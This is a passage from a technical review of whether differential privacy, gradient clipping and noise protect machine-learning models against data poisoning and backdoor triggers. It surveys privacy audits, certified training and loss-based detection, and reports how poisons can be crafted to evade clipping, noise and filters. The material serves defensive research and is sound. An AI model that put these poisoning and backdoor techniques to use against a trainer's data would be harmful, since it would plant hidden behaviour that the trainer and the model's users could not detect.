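With ε = 0.1, 20 copies can change a probability by at most 63 percentage points. This is tighter than the limit of 76 points from replacing ε with 20ε in the formula for one copy. No analysis can lower the limit below 63, because counting the copies, adding random noise and publishing the result can change a probability by that much. The published count is equally useful for learning a true fact and for planting a false one.

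Resolving this conflict requires information from outside the 60 records. The hospital could check reports against a trusted source or limit how many each clinic may submit, but differential privacy does neither. Contradictory evidence in the data also helps. If 10,000 honest records showed that the drug did not have this side effect, 60 false ones might change the model little. The data usually contains no such evidence against a backdoor trigger, because the attacker can choose a phrase or pixel pattern that appears nowhere else in it.

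### When privacy tolerates a constant share of poisons

For some statistical questions, the same inequality gives strong protection. Let β be the probability that a private procedure gives a wrong answer on clean data. By the group formula with δ = 0, the probability of a wrong answer stays below 50% as long as

k < (ln(1/β) − ln 2) / ε

The guarantee stops limiting the poison's effect at roughly k = ln(1/β)/ε poisoned records. If β shrinks exponentially as the dataset grows, ln(1/β) grows in proportion to the number of records, and so does k.

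A private poll shows how this can happen. Of 10,000 people, 6,000 prefer option A and 4,000 prefer B. The pollster counts the votes for A, adds Laplace noise with scale 10, and declares A the winner if the result exceeds 5,000. Changing one vote changes the count by at most one, so the poll is private with ε = 0.1. On clean data, B wins only if the noise is below −1,000, which happens with probability ½e^(−100), or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The formula then allows for just under 1,000 changed votes, almost 10% of the total. The formula is exact here, since switching 1,000 votes from A to B would produce a tie.

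*Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics* (Dwork and Lei, 2009) made an early connection between the two fields. A robust statistic, such as the median, barely moves when a few records change, so it is a good starting point for a private one. *Privacy Induces Robustness* (Georgiev and Hopkins, 2022) showed, in the other direction, that a private algorithm which is accurate with very high probability stays accurate when an attacker corrupts a constant fraction of the data. *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2023) gave a general method for turning robust estimators into private ones. The method favours answers that the robust estimator would give after only a few changes to the data.

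These results carry over poorly to a neural network's answer on one input. The poll's failure probability is tiny because thousands of people answered the same question and the margin was large. A network may have few relevant examples for an unusual image, and its failure rate on that image may be several per cent. Even if the failure rate were tiny, confirming it would require training an impractical number of models.

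DP-SGD also has a δ above zero, which limits k even if the procedure never fails on clean data. Under the group formula with VaultGemma's ε and δ, a failure probability of zero on clean data can rise above 50% after 13 changes. For this argument to cover a constant share of poisons, δ would have to shrink exponentially with the size of the dataset, as β does, and trainers don't usually make it nearly that small.

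## Attacking private learners to measure how much influence poisons really have

When a privacy bound becomes vacuous, it no longer rules out an attack, but the attack may still fail. Researchers therefore measure how much influence poisons really have by attacking privately trained models and comparing the results with the bound.

### Attacks on two simple private learners

Ma and colleagues, who proved the limit on an attack's expected cost, also tested how close an attacker could get to it. They attacked two private training methods that are simpler than DP-SGD. Output perturbation trains a model as usual and then adds random noise to its parameters. Objective perturbation adds a random term to the function that training minimises. The attacks altered existing records step by step to lower the expected cost.

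One set of experiments used 317 artificial points in two dimensions and logistic regression under objective perturbation, with ε = 0.1. In one attack, the attacker tried to minimize half the squared distance between the model's parameters and chosen values. This loss was 3.43 with 10 altered points and 1.20 with all 317 altered. In another, the attacker wanted the model to separate the classes along a different line, and the attacker's loss was 0.49 with 10 altered points and 0.32 with 317. The theorem allows much larger reductions. Ten changes could cut the attacker's loss to 37% of its value on clean data, and 317 could divide it by about 60 trillion.

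The attacks also worked on real data. One dataset described 310 orthopaedic patients, and the attacker wanted a model with ε = 0.1 to classify ten similar patients with abnormal spines as normal. If a model gives the two labels equal probability, the attacker's loss is 0.69. Altering between 20 and 100 patients' records brought the loss below that level under both kinds of perturbation. In a dataset of 1,598 red wines, the attacker wanted a model with ε = 1 to give one of the worst wines a high rating. Altering 100 wines, about 6.3% of the data, reduced the attacker's loss substantially. With that many changes, the theorem's lower limit on the loss is practically zero.

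A gap remained between the attacks' results and the limit in every experiment. Ma and colleagues suggest that their attacks may have been too weak, or that the limit may be loose because it ignores how the learner works. For output perturbation, the limit is loose if the attacker wants exact parameter values. The best this attacker can do is put the model exactly on target before the noise moves it away. The noise is equally large whatever the data, so the model's average squared distance from the target can't fall below the noise's average squared length. The theorem's lower limit on this squared distance approaches zero as k grows, so no attack could close that part of the gap.

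### Turning error rates into a measured ε

The resources an attack needs depend on the attacker's goal, which makes attacks hard to compare. A privacy audit instead measures the poisons' influence on the same scale as the privacy guarantee. The auditor trains many models on clean data and many on the same data with a poison set, then uses a test to guess which models were trained on the poisons. For example, the test might flag a model whose error on the poisons is unusually low.

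Let a be the share of clean models that the test wrongly flags, and t the share of poisoned models that it correctly flags. If δ = 0, group privacy lets k poisons multiply the chance of a flag by at most e^(kε). Therefore

ε ≥ ln(t / a) / k

The same reasoning applied to models without a flag gives ε ≥ ln((1 − a) / (1 − t)) / k, and the auditor uses the larger of the two bounds.

Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models on clean data and 1,000 on data with four poisons, and the test flags 50 of the clean models and 400 of the poisoned ones. The first formula gives ln(0.40 / 0.05) / 4, or 0.52. These shares could be off by chance, so the auditor replaces them with Clopper–Pearson limits. At 99% overall confidence, the poisoned share t is at least 36% and the clean share a is at most about 7%, which lowers the result to 0.41. If the proof gives ε = 2, the true value probably lies between 0.41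 and 2.

Dividing by k is valid only when δ = 0. Otherwise the auditor has to solve the full group formula for ε. The figures before division are also useful to a defender, since they show that four poisons made one outcome at least five times as likely.

The number of models trained limits how large an ε an audit can detect. With 500 models trained with one poisoned example and 500 without it, even a perfect test can't show an ε above 4.54 at 99% confidence.

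### The first audits of DP-SGD by poisoning

Jagielski and colleagues audited DP-SGD this way in 2020, using logistic regression and small neural networks. They trained these models on 6,000 images of T-shirts and trousers from Fashion-MNIST, 10,000 images of aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, and 10,000 shopping records from Purchase-100.

An ordinary backdoor triggered by a white square had little measurable effect. Its measured ε on Fashion-MNIST was at most 0.11, even when training clipped gradients but added no noise, because such backdoors rely on long gradients, which clipping shortens. Jagielski and colleagues therefore designed poisons that push the model in a direction in which clean records vary little, so that even a short gradient stands out. In one comparison on shopping records, with a proved ε of 4, these poisons gave a measured ε of 0.46, compared with 0.04 for membership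 inference, which uses a model's error on a record to guess whether the model trained on it.

The table shows their results for neural networks at 99% confidence. Each figure is the highest over four poison counts (1, 2, 4 and 8) and three clipping norms. "Fixed start" means every model began training with the same parameters.

| Proved ε | Fashion-MNIST, fixed start | Fashion-MNIST, random start | Purchase-100, random start |
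|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 1.90 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 2.43 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| None (no noise) | 4.54 | 0.79 | 4.52 |

When training started from fixed parameters, the measured ε was four to seven times smaller than the proved one. The results without noise, in the bottom row, help explain why. On Purchase-100, the attack was almost perfect without noise, so noise clearly made the poisons harder to detect. On Fashion-MNIST with random starting parameters, the audit measured an ε of only 0.79 without noise, so the low figures in that column are weak evidence that noise protected the model. Random starting parameters make the models differ, which can hide the poisons' effect in the test.

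The measured ε also depended on the clipping norm, although the proved ε doesn't. On Fashion-MNIST with a random start and a proved ε of 8, reducing the clipping norm from 2 to 0.5 lowered the measured ε from 0.53 to 0.07. Training accuracy was between 96% and 98% at every setting.

### Giving the attacker more power

The proof for DP-SGD assumes an attacker who sees every noisy gradient sum and can choose a record's gradient directly. *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) tested how much these powers matter by auditing DP-SGD with six attackers of increasing strength.

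The weakest attacker added an ordinary record to the data and could only query the finished model. On CIFAR-10 with a proved ε of 4, this attacker's test flagged 1.7% of the models trained with the record and 0.2% of those trained without it. Those rates would suggest an ε of 2.1, but 1,000 trials established a lower bound of only 0.31. Much of the gap between 0.31 and the proved 4 is therefore due to statistical uncertainty.

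On Purchase-100 with a proved ε of 2, an attacker who crafted one record and saw all the intermediate models reached a measured ε of 0.25, and one who could change the record at each step reached 0.37. The strongest attacker, who chose the gradients and the whole dataset, reached 3.6 against a proved ε of 4. Better accounting therefore can't lower the proved ε much without assuming a weaker attacker.

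This result is about detecting a record, which is easier than steering a model. Nasr and colleagues removed the variation that other records cause by using data that the starting model already labelled perfectly and setting the learning rate to zero. The model learned nothing, and the attacker only had to detect a chosen gradient in the noisy sums. The experiment confirms that the privacy analysis is nearly tight, but it doesn't show that a poisoner can change a finished model's behaviour by as much as the bound permits.

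Two years later, *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) closed the gap on ordinary datasets with only two training runs. The attacker still saw every update and inserted chosen gradients. Two runs were enough because each training step provided an observation and the researchers converted error rates into ε differently.

The new conversion uses the shape of Gaussian noise. In the invented audit above, the limits were 36% and 7% with four poisons. If the guarantee is Gaussian, then

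μ ≥ (Φ⁻¹(0.36) − Φ⁻¹(0.07)) / 4 = 0.28

This corresponds to an ε of about 1.0 at δ = 0.00001, compared with 0.41 from the simple ratio. Both figures come from the same models and the same test, so the conversion alone can make a tight guarantee look loose. For Gaussian noise with a true ε of 1, even the best possible test gives only 0.3 by the simple ratio if it wrongly flags 23% of clean models. The figure of 1.0 is valid only if the Gaussian assumption holds.

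Large models are too expensive to train hundreds of times, so some auditors plant many detectable records, called canaries, in a single training run. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, the best such audits of DP-SGD by mid-2025 measured an ε of about 4.5 when the proved ε was 8, even when auditors could choose gradients and see every training step. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) raised the measured share to between 63% and 84% of the theoretical limit. Its audit also caught coding errors that would invalidate a poisoning bound, such as scaling the noise to half the clipping norm in use.

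### Attackers who see only the finished model

Someone who plants records on the web usually doesn't see any intermediate models, so the closest audits let the attacker choose a record and examine only the finished model. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, strengthened such an audit by choosing the worst possible starting parameters, which the privacy proof allows. With a proved ε of 10, they measured an ε of 6.48 on the full MNIST dataset and 4.96 on CIFAR-10. On samples of 1,000 records, the figures were 7.21 and 6.95. Most poisoners can't choose the starting parameters, but someone who publishes a pretrained model for others to fine-tune can.

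Some of these figures are too high. Auditors must choose a threshold for flagging a model, and many tried several thresholds on the same results and reported the one that gave the largest ε. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) reanalysed two audits of finished models that did this, including Annamalai and De Cristofaro's. The best valid method reduced the lower bound on ε by 74% when the proved ε was 1, and by 12% when it was 10. The evidence that the guarantee is nearly tight against this kind of attacker is therefore much weaker when ε is small, which is also when a bound on poisoning is most useful.

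### Weak attackers or weak attacks

Nasr and colleagues (2021) give two possible explanations for a low measured ε. Real attackers may be weaker than the worst case, so private training protects better than the proof guarantees. Or the researchers' attacks may have been weak, and stronger ones would come closer to the bound.

One way to separate these readings is to improve the attack without giving the attacker more power. If the measured ε rises, the earlier figure was too low because the attack was weak. This happened when Jagielski and colleagues replaced ordinary backdoors with poisons designed to withstand clipping. It happened again with language models in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026), which fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, with clipping and very weak noise. The study's new canaries were detectable at its threshold, a 75% detection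 rate with 25% false alarms, but the older ones were not.

Only proofs that account for real attackers' limits can show that they are weaker than the worst case, because a failed attack doesn't rule out a better one. Nasr and colleagues note that such proofs exist for convex models, whose training objective has no misleading local minima, and that hiding the intermediate steps gives these models a substantially stronger guarantee. They knew of no comparable method for general deep networks. In 2025, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* still described tight audits in which the attacker plants a record and sees only the finished model as a goal for future research. For an ordinary poisoner, neither proofs nor attacks have closed the gap between the proved ε and the influence that attacks have demonstrated. A malicious participant in federated training can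 send chosen gradients and see intermediate models, so the proved ε is a more realistic guide to what that attacker can do.

In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (August 2026), Modi, Balaji and colleagues showed that a measured ε can fall sharply while the proved ε stays the same. They trained image classifiers with a proved ε of 10, and the clipping-aware poisons of Jagielski and colleagues gave a measured ε of 3.46 on MNIST and 2.93 on CIFAR-10. They then added a filter that discarded the five records with the largest gradients in each class after each pass over the data. Over the whole run, this removed 8.3% of MNIST and 10% of CIFAR-10. The measured ε fell to zero on both datasets, while test accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

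The proved ε remains valid because the filter scores each record using only that record and the privately trained model. But the filter doesn't improve the proved guarantee, so a defender who adds it can't certify robustness to more poisons than before. Modi and colleagues accept that the filter may really reduce a record's influence, or that current audits may be unable to detect what remains. When they tried canaries designed to evade the filter, it still lowered the measured ε. In their main experiments, however, they planted one record at a time, and hundreds of coordinated poisons might not stand out in the same way.

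## Clipping and noise without a meaningful guarantee: clean-label and label-flipping attacks

A defender can clip gradients and add noise without seeking a useful privacy guarantee. Adding less noise preserves more of the model's accuracy, but then the only evidence of protection comes from tests against particular attacks. Hong and colleagues proposed this approach in 2020 under the name gradient shaping. They aimed to weaken any kind of poisoning by making poison gradients more like clean ones in length and direction. To do this, they used DP-SGD and chose its settings without regard to ε.

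Their experiments, like others from 2020 and 2021, used models that are small by current standards.

### How poison gradients differ from clean ones

To compare the gradients of poisoned and clean images, Hong and colleagues overlaid images of coats, faintly or strongly, on images of dresses from Fashion-MNIST and kept the label "dress". They added 100 of these poisons to 10,800 ordinary images of dresses and coats and trained a logistic regression model for 40 passes. The average gradient of the poisons was longer than that of the clean images and pointed partly in the opposite direction. Both differences became steadier as the coat became more visible. The difference in length grew when they retrained a neural network that had already learned the clean images, because the gradients of those images had shrunk.

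An average gradient can be long because the individual gradients are long or because they point in similar directions. Clean gradients that point in many directions partly cancel out, while the gradients of a hundred similar poisons mostly add up. Comparing averages doesn't show which is the cause. This matters for the defence because clipping shortens long gradients but does nothing about poisons whose gradients have ordinary length and all point the same way.

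### Label flipping, and an attack that clipping didn't stop

Hong and colleagues used the same task, telling dresses from coats with logistic regression, to test attacks that aim to lower the model's overall accuracy. They reported the damage as the share of the original accuracy lost, so a fall from 80% to 76% counts as 5%. The largest attacks added 4,320 poisoned examples, equal to 40% of the number of clean images.

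Adding that many images with flipped labels lowered the undefended model's accuracy by 2.8%. Clipping at C = 4 reduced the drop to 1.1%, and clipping norms of 1 and 0.1 did no better. Adding noise to the clipped gradients made the drop larger again. All of the protection therefore came from clipping, although the attack was weak even without a defense.

The other attack, which Steinhardt, Koh and Liang published in 2017, uses optimisation to select the poisoned examples. It lowered the undefended model's accuracy by 17.8%. Clipping at 4 or 8 didn't reduce this drop, clipping at 2 increased it to 21.7%, and noise made little difference.

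Hong and colleagues found 3,970 copies of a single coat image among the poisons, along with 350 dress images of just two types. An average batch of 300 records would contain about 79 copies of the coat. Clipping limits each copy's gradient to length C, but 79 identical gradients of that length add up to 79C. The clean images' gradients partly cancel, and clipping shortens them too. The model learned the poisons first, classifying over 90% of them as labelled while its accuracy on the clean training images stayed below 80%.

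Hong and colleagues call this attack unrealistic, and a simple search for duplicates would find the copies. An attacker might evade that search by varying the copies slightly while keeping their gradients similar.

### One feature-collision poison and many

For the targeted attack, Hong and colleagues used feature collision, the clean-label method of Shafahi and colleagues. They first trained each model on clean data for 100 passes, then retrained it for 50 passes on the same data with poison added. They used logistic regression and a small neural network on Purchase-100 shopping records, a similar network on Fashion-MNIST, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

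For each of 100 targets, they tried up to 100 candidates for the single poisoned example. They counted a target as hit if any candidate caused the wrong classification at any point during retraining. An attacker who had to pick one candidate without testing it on the victim's model would succeed less often.

| Attack | Model and data | Defence | Targets hit | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
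| One poison | Logistic regression, Purchase-100 | None | 46.6% | – |
| One poison | Logistic regression, Purchase-100 | C = 0.1 | 9.3% | Under 10% |
| One poison | Logistic regression, Purchase-100 | C = 4, σ = 0.01 | 9.0% | Under 10% |
| One poison | Small network, Fashion-MNIST | C = 1 | 1.3% | 4% |
| One poison | Small network, Fashion-MNIST | C = 2, σ = 0.8 | 0% | Under 10% |
| One poison | Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | None | 50.0% | – |
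| One poison | Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | C = 0.1 | 21.0% | 48% |
| One poison | Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | Clipping, σ = 0.4 | 21.2% | 15% |
| Many poisons | Logistic regression, Purchase-100 | C = 0.1 | Over 94% | 1% |
| Many poisons | Logistic regression, Purchase-100 | C = 4, σ = 0.4 | 7.1% | 75% |
| Many poisons | Small network, Purchase-100 | C = 4, σ = 1 | 0% | 61% |

Clipping alone worked well against a single poison on the simpler tasks. In one retraining run on shopping records, the poison's gradient was on average 7.5 times as long as the average clean gradient without the defence, and 1.1 times as long with C = 4 and σ = 0.1. The defence worked much less well on CIFAR-10, where clipping tightly enough to more than halve the attack's success also cut the model's accuracy almost in half. The setting with noise did better, presumably because it allowed a larger clipping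 norm, since noise alone shouldn't improve accuracy.

Attacks that used several poisons together worked despite clipping. On the shopping records, reducing C from 8 to 0.1 raised the average number of poisons needed from 1.1 to 5.4, but the attack still hit over 94% of targets, and an attacker who can plant one poison can usually plant five.

Noise stopped the larger attacks only at settings where the model lost most of its accuracy. Suppose k poisons all push in one direction with gradients of length C. Each enters about qT of the T training steps, so their pushes add up to kqTC. The noise in that direction adds up to about σC√T, because independent random values partly cancel. The ratio of push to noise is therefore

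kq√T/σ

This is approximately kμ, the quantity that determines the Gaussian limit when σ is large. In the experiment with σ = 0.4, q was about 0.01 and T about 5,000, so 27 such poisons would produce a push almost 50 times the noise. The noise was therefore too weak to hide them if their gradients stayed long and pointed in the same direction. The attack may have failed mainly because a model that has lost 75% of its accuracy has learned little from any of its data.

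One setting in the table may give a meaningful guarantee. For Fashion-MNIST with σ = 0.8, the formula of Bu and colleagues gives μ ≈ 0.56 for the 50 passes of retraining, if records enter the batches independently. One poisoned record could then raise a 1% baseline to at most about 4%. But Hong and colleagues' written algorithm adds noise with standard deviation σ, not σC. If their code did the same, the noise was half as strong at C = 2, μ was above 6, and the limit rises from 4% to nearly 100%. Anyone who reuses published settings should check which convention they follow.

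Some resistance also remained when the defender used DP-SGD only before the poison arrived. Hong and colleagues trained a model on clean shopping records with C = 4 and σ = 0.01, then retrained it on poisoned data without clipping or noise. One poison hit 16.7% of targets, compared with 46.6% when the original model was trained normally. With more poisons the attack hit every target in both cases, but it needed an average of 3.5 poisons against the model first trained with DP-SGD and 1.8 against the other. Differential privacy can't explain this, because it covers only the records used in the private stage. In a two-dimensional example, the privately trained model was more confident near the boundary between classes, so a poison might have to change the parameters more to move a target across it.

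### What clipping limits on its own

Clipping without noise provides no differential privacy, but it does limit each training step. Let a batch hold B records, of which k are poisons, and let η be the learning rate. After clipping, the poisons contribute at most kC to the sum of gradients. Training divides the sum by B and multiplies it by η, so their direct contribution moves the parameters by at most

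ηkC/B

In the retraining on shopping records, η was 0.08 and B was 100. With C = 4, one poisoned record could move the parameters by at most 0.0032 in a step. With C = 0.1, the limit was 0.00008. If a poisoned record replaces a clean one instead of being added to the batch, the step can differ from the clean step by up to twice these limits.

The sum of these limits over the whole run doesn't bound the poison's total effect, because it leaves out the poison's indirect effect on the gradients of clean records. If each step could enlarge the gap between the poisoned and clean runs by 1%, then 5,000 steps could enlarge it by a factor of about 4 × 10²¹. Actual training is rarely so unstable, but clipping doesn't rule it out. Even a small gap in the parameters can change a prediction, since an image may lie close to the boundary between two classes.

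DP-SGD's privacy proof covers this indirect effect, but only because of the noise. Without noise, a proof has to follow the gap through training.

### Following the gap through training

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to do this. The method keeps a range for every parameter, wide enough to include any value that the permitted poisoning could produce. Each range starts as a single number. At every step, the method calculates how much each clean record's gradient could vary within the current ranges, adds the largest effect the poisoned records could have, and widens the ranges to match.

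If an attacker may insert any record, the method needs clipping, because otherwise one poisoned record could make the ranges infinitely wide. It clips each coordinate of a gradient to between −κ and κ, instead of limiting the gradient's length. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, give the rule for an attacker who replaces n records in a batch of b. To find the highest possible average in one coordinate, they drop the n lowest clean values, add nκ to the sum of the rest, and divide by b. To find the lowest, they drop the n highest, subtract nκ from the sum of the rest, and divide by b.

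Suppose a batch has four records whose gradients in one coordinate are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, with an average of 0.25. If κ = 1 and the attacker may replace one record, the highest average is (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 1)/4 = 0.475, and the lowest is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 − 1)/4 = −0.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, clean training would lower the parameter by 0.025. With poisoning, the parameter could fall by up to 0.0475 or rise by up to 0.01. At the next step, the four clean gradients become ranges too, because the parameter could lie anywhere between these two extremes.

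After training, the method computes the range of scores the model could give each class under the permitted poisoning. If the lowest possible score for one class is above the highest for every other class, the poisoning could not have changed the prediction. The certificate covers a single model and doesn't require votes from a thousand others. Training typically took less than twice as long as usual. The certificate assumes that the starting parameters, the order of the data and the other training settings stay fixed.

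The certificates are still limited because the ranges allow every parameter to take its worst value at once, which no real set of poisons could achieve. This overestimate grows with each training step and each layer, so useful results often require larger batches or fewer passes over the data than normal. The 2025 framework includes more exact calculations, but these involve optimisation problems that quickly require too much computation.

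In 2024, Sosnin and colleagues compared their method with other defences against flipped labels on MNIST, after reducing each image to 32 numbers. Their method certified more predictions than randomised smoothing, a method for linear models, when few labels were flipped, but it never beat voting across 3,000 models trained on separate parts of the data.

They also fine-tuned the last layer of a network to tell normal from abnormal retinal scans. Each batch held 6,000 scans, half of them from a disease class that was new to the model and that the attacker could poison. Fine-tuning improved the model's accuracy, and the certificate guaranteed some improvement as long as the attacker could mislabel fewer than about 600 scans per batch, or 20% of the new class. The certificates were weaker against attackers who could insert arbitrary scans with arbitrary labels.

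These counts are per batch because the method assumes the attacker can change up to n records in every batch. If the defender doesn't know how the poisons are spread across batches, the certificate covers only n poisons in the whole dataset, since they might all be in one batch.

### Poisons that match a chosen gradient

Geiping and colleagues' gradient matching attack is a harder test for gradient shaping because the attacker matches only the direction of the mislabelled target's gradient, not its length. On CIFAR-10, these poisons succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 61% for poisons made to match the gradient's length too. Clipping preserves direction, so there is little reason to expect it to stop this attack by itself.

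The published tests of "DP-SGD" against these poisons used a different procedure from the one Abadi and colleagues defined. Geiping and colleagues clipped the average gradient of each batch to length 1, not each record's gradient, and varied only the amount of noise. The drop in attack success described earlier therefore did not come from private training in the strict sense. *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) also clipped by batch, because its network used batch normalisation, which rescales by batch averages and so rules out clipping by record.

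Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) give the most detailed figures in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, 1% of the data, in which no pixel value was changed by more than 16. In the adapted attack, the attacker took the defence into account when making the poisons. Each figure is an average over 20 runs.

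| Defence | Success, ordinary attack | Success, adapted attack | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Clipping and noise of 0.01 | 77% | 86% | 91.3% |
| Clipping and noise of 0.05 | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |
| Averaging four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| Training on the hardest of four altered copies | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |

Noise of 0.01 barely affected accuracy or the attack, and 86.25% of attacks in the 2021 experiments succeeded at this level. Noise of 0.05 almost eliminated the ordinary attack, but it lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points, and the adapted attack still succeeded 40% of the time. With only 20 runs, chance could explain a difference of a few points, but probably not a rise from 1% to 40%.

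Geiping and colleagues describe a countermeasure they call trivial, in which an attacker who knows the noise level applies the same clipping and noise to the poisons' gradient while designing them. The attacker draws fresh noise each time they check the gradient's direction, which favours poisons whose gradient keeps pointing the intended way despite the noise.

The last two rows of the table show defences that change the images instead of the gradients. One trains the model on blends of four images. The other makes four copies of each image with random patches blacked out and trains on the copy with the highest loss. Both kept more accuracy than gradient noise of 0.05, and the second also resisted the adapted attack better. Gradient noise was therefore not the best of these defences, even as a heuristic.

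Clipping a batch's average gradient instead of each record's gradient also weakens the privacy guarantee that noise can provide. A single record with a very long gradient could reverse the direction of the whole clipped average. With a clipping norm of 1, this would change the average by up to 2. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 in each coordinate of the average, that change is 40 standard deviations, which is too large for the noise to provide meaningful privacy.

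If training had clipped each record's gradient to length 1, the same noise over batches of 128 would have meant σ = 6.4. Over 40 passes this gives μ ≈ 0.05, about the same as the certified ResNet-18 models discussed earlier. The guarantee would be strong for one record but far too weak for 500. Accuracy would probably have been lower, because clipping would also have shortened many clean gradients.

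### Poisons that don't need long gradients

Ordinary poisons often rely on long gradients. Jagielski and colleagues explain why for logistic regression, where a record's gradient grows in proportion to the model's error on it. Without clipping, an attacker who doubles that error needs half as many poisons for the same effect. Clipping limits each gradient to length C, so increasing the error further doesn't help once the gradient reaches that limit. The attacker then needs poisons that work at length C, such as the clipping-aware poisons from Jagielski and colleagues.

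An attacker can also keep the gradients small from the start. *HaS-Nets* (2020) tested a backdoor whose poisons carried low-confidence labels, which should produce smaller errors and therefore smaller gradients. Against a small network on Fashion-MNIST with C = 4 and a noise level of 0.01, the backdoor succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 10% to 20% for ordinary backdoor poisons. On a convolutional network, however, the ordinary poisons did better, so a defender can't judge the risk from one architecture.

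A defender can also use gradients to choose which records to leave out. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, found that when an attacker can make only small changes to images, only some of the poisons have gradients close enough to the target's to matter. The gradients of those poisons move away from the rest of their class and become isolated. Dropping isolated records during training greatly reduced the success of gradient matching attacks.

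Looking for outliers in the network's features had worked much less well. When Geiping and colleagues removed 500 suspicious images this way, 248 were poisons on average, compared with the 200 that random removal would have caught. Filtering by gradient seems more promising because the attack depends on gradients, but an attacker could adapt by trying to make poisons that work without standing out from the clean data.

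## Backdoor triggers in centrally trained models

Clipping and noise are less effective against a backdoor than against a single targeted error, because hundreds of poisoned examples can teach the model the same simple feature. The examples may show different objects, but they share a trigger and usually a label. When their gradients are summed, the parts that depend on the object partly cancel, while the parts that depend on the trigger add up. Clean records rarely contain the trigger, so training on them does little to weaken the backdoor. In an attack on one photograph of a dog, by contrast, correctly labelled photographs of similar dogs keep pulling the model back towards the right answer.

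The certified CIFAR-10 classifiers described earlier trained for 3,125 steps on batches of about 128 images out of 50,000, with σ = 3. Suppose an attacker plants 500 poisons, and a tenth of each poison's clipped gradient, or 0.1C, pushes the model towards learning the trigger. An average batch contains 1.28 poisons, with a combined push of 0.128C, far less than the noise of 3C. Over the whole run, the pushes add up to 400C, while the noise partly cancels and reaches only about 168C. A single poison's pushes would add up to just 0.8C. The real total would be lower because poisons push less as the model learns the trigger, but by then the attack is already working.

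Certificates that cover both the poisons and the trigger work only for faint triggers, so the evidence on visible ones comes from experiments.

### Finding poisons by their high loss

In *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy*, Du, Jia and Song (2019) proposed using private training to find poisoned records. They trained a model with clipping and noise, then measured its loss on every training record. A model that has learned the common patterns but not the backdoor does not predict the poisoned records' false labels, so its loss on them is high. The trainer can sort the records by loss and inspect or delete those with the highest loss.

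The test used the 60,000 digits of MNIST. The attack reversed four pixels in the corner of an image and labelled each digit as the next one up, with 9 becoming 0. The detection score in the table is the share of flagged records that are actually poisoned, averaged as the trainer flags more and more records. Flagging records in random order would score about 0.5% with 300 poisoned records and 5% with 3,000.

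| Poisons | Training | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Ordinary | 47.9% | 98.9% | 73.0% |
| 300 | Clipping only | 0.2% | 97.7% | 91.2% |
| 600 | Ordinary | 97.1% | 99.0% | 27.0% |
| 600 | Clipping only | 0.4% | 97.8% | 92.1% |
| 600 | Clipping, σ = 0.1 | 0.3% | 97.7% | 94.9% |
| 3,000 | Ordinary | 98.1% | 99.1% | 14.9% |
| 3,000 | Clipping only | 0.3% | 97.5% | 95.3% |
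| 3,000 | Clipping, σ = 0.1 | 0.4% | 97.3% | 95.3% |

With ordinary training, detection got worse as the attack got better, because a model that has learned the backdoor has a low loss on the poisoned examples. Clipping alone almost fixed this, and adding noise improved detection by at most a few points. The noise was too weak to give a useful guarantee. Even at σ = 0.5, the highest level in the backdoor tests, the formula of Bu and colleagues gives μ ≈ 3.3, and the Gaussian limit from a 1% baseline exceeds 50% with a single poisoned example.

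Du and colleagues also proved that a private model's loss on outliers must exceed its loss on ordinary records by some minimum. With losses between 0 and 1 and k outliers in the training data, this minimum is at most 1 − 2(e^(kε) − 1). With 300 poisoned records, it is positive only if ε is below about 0.00135, so the theorem doesn't explain the results in the table.

Surprisingly, clipping stopped 3,000 poisons, perhaps partly because of the labelling rule. The trigger alone didn't determine the label, so the model had to combine it with the digit, and poisons made from different digits pushed the model towards different labels. A backdoor that sends every input to one class would probably be harder to stop.

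Noise mattered more in a test that mixed letters in among the digits and used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it. When letters made up 10% of the training images, the detection score was 72.2% with ordinary training, 77.8% with clipping and 97.1% with σ = 10. When letters made up 0.1%, the same noise lowered the score from 99.9% to 90.2%. The best noise level therefore depends on the number of outliers, which a defender usually doesn't know.

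The advantage of detection over prevention is that the trainer can delete the suspicious records and then train an ordinary model, without the accuracy loss of private training. But the deletion has to be thorough, because removing 80% of the 3,000 poisons would leave 600, which were enough for 97.1% success with ordinary training. The trainer would also delete some honest records, since a badly written digit can have a high loss too.

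### Teachers that vote

In *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) compared DP-SGD with other private training methods: PATE, which uses private voting, and two methods that protect only the labels. They chose two classes at random, put a 4 × 4 patch on half the training images of one class and gave those images the other class's label. On CIFAR-10, this produced about 2,500 poisoned images, or 5% of the training data. For CIFAR-10, they trained only the final layers of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

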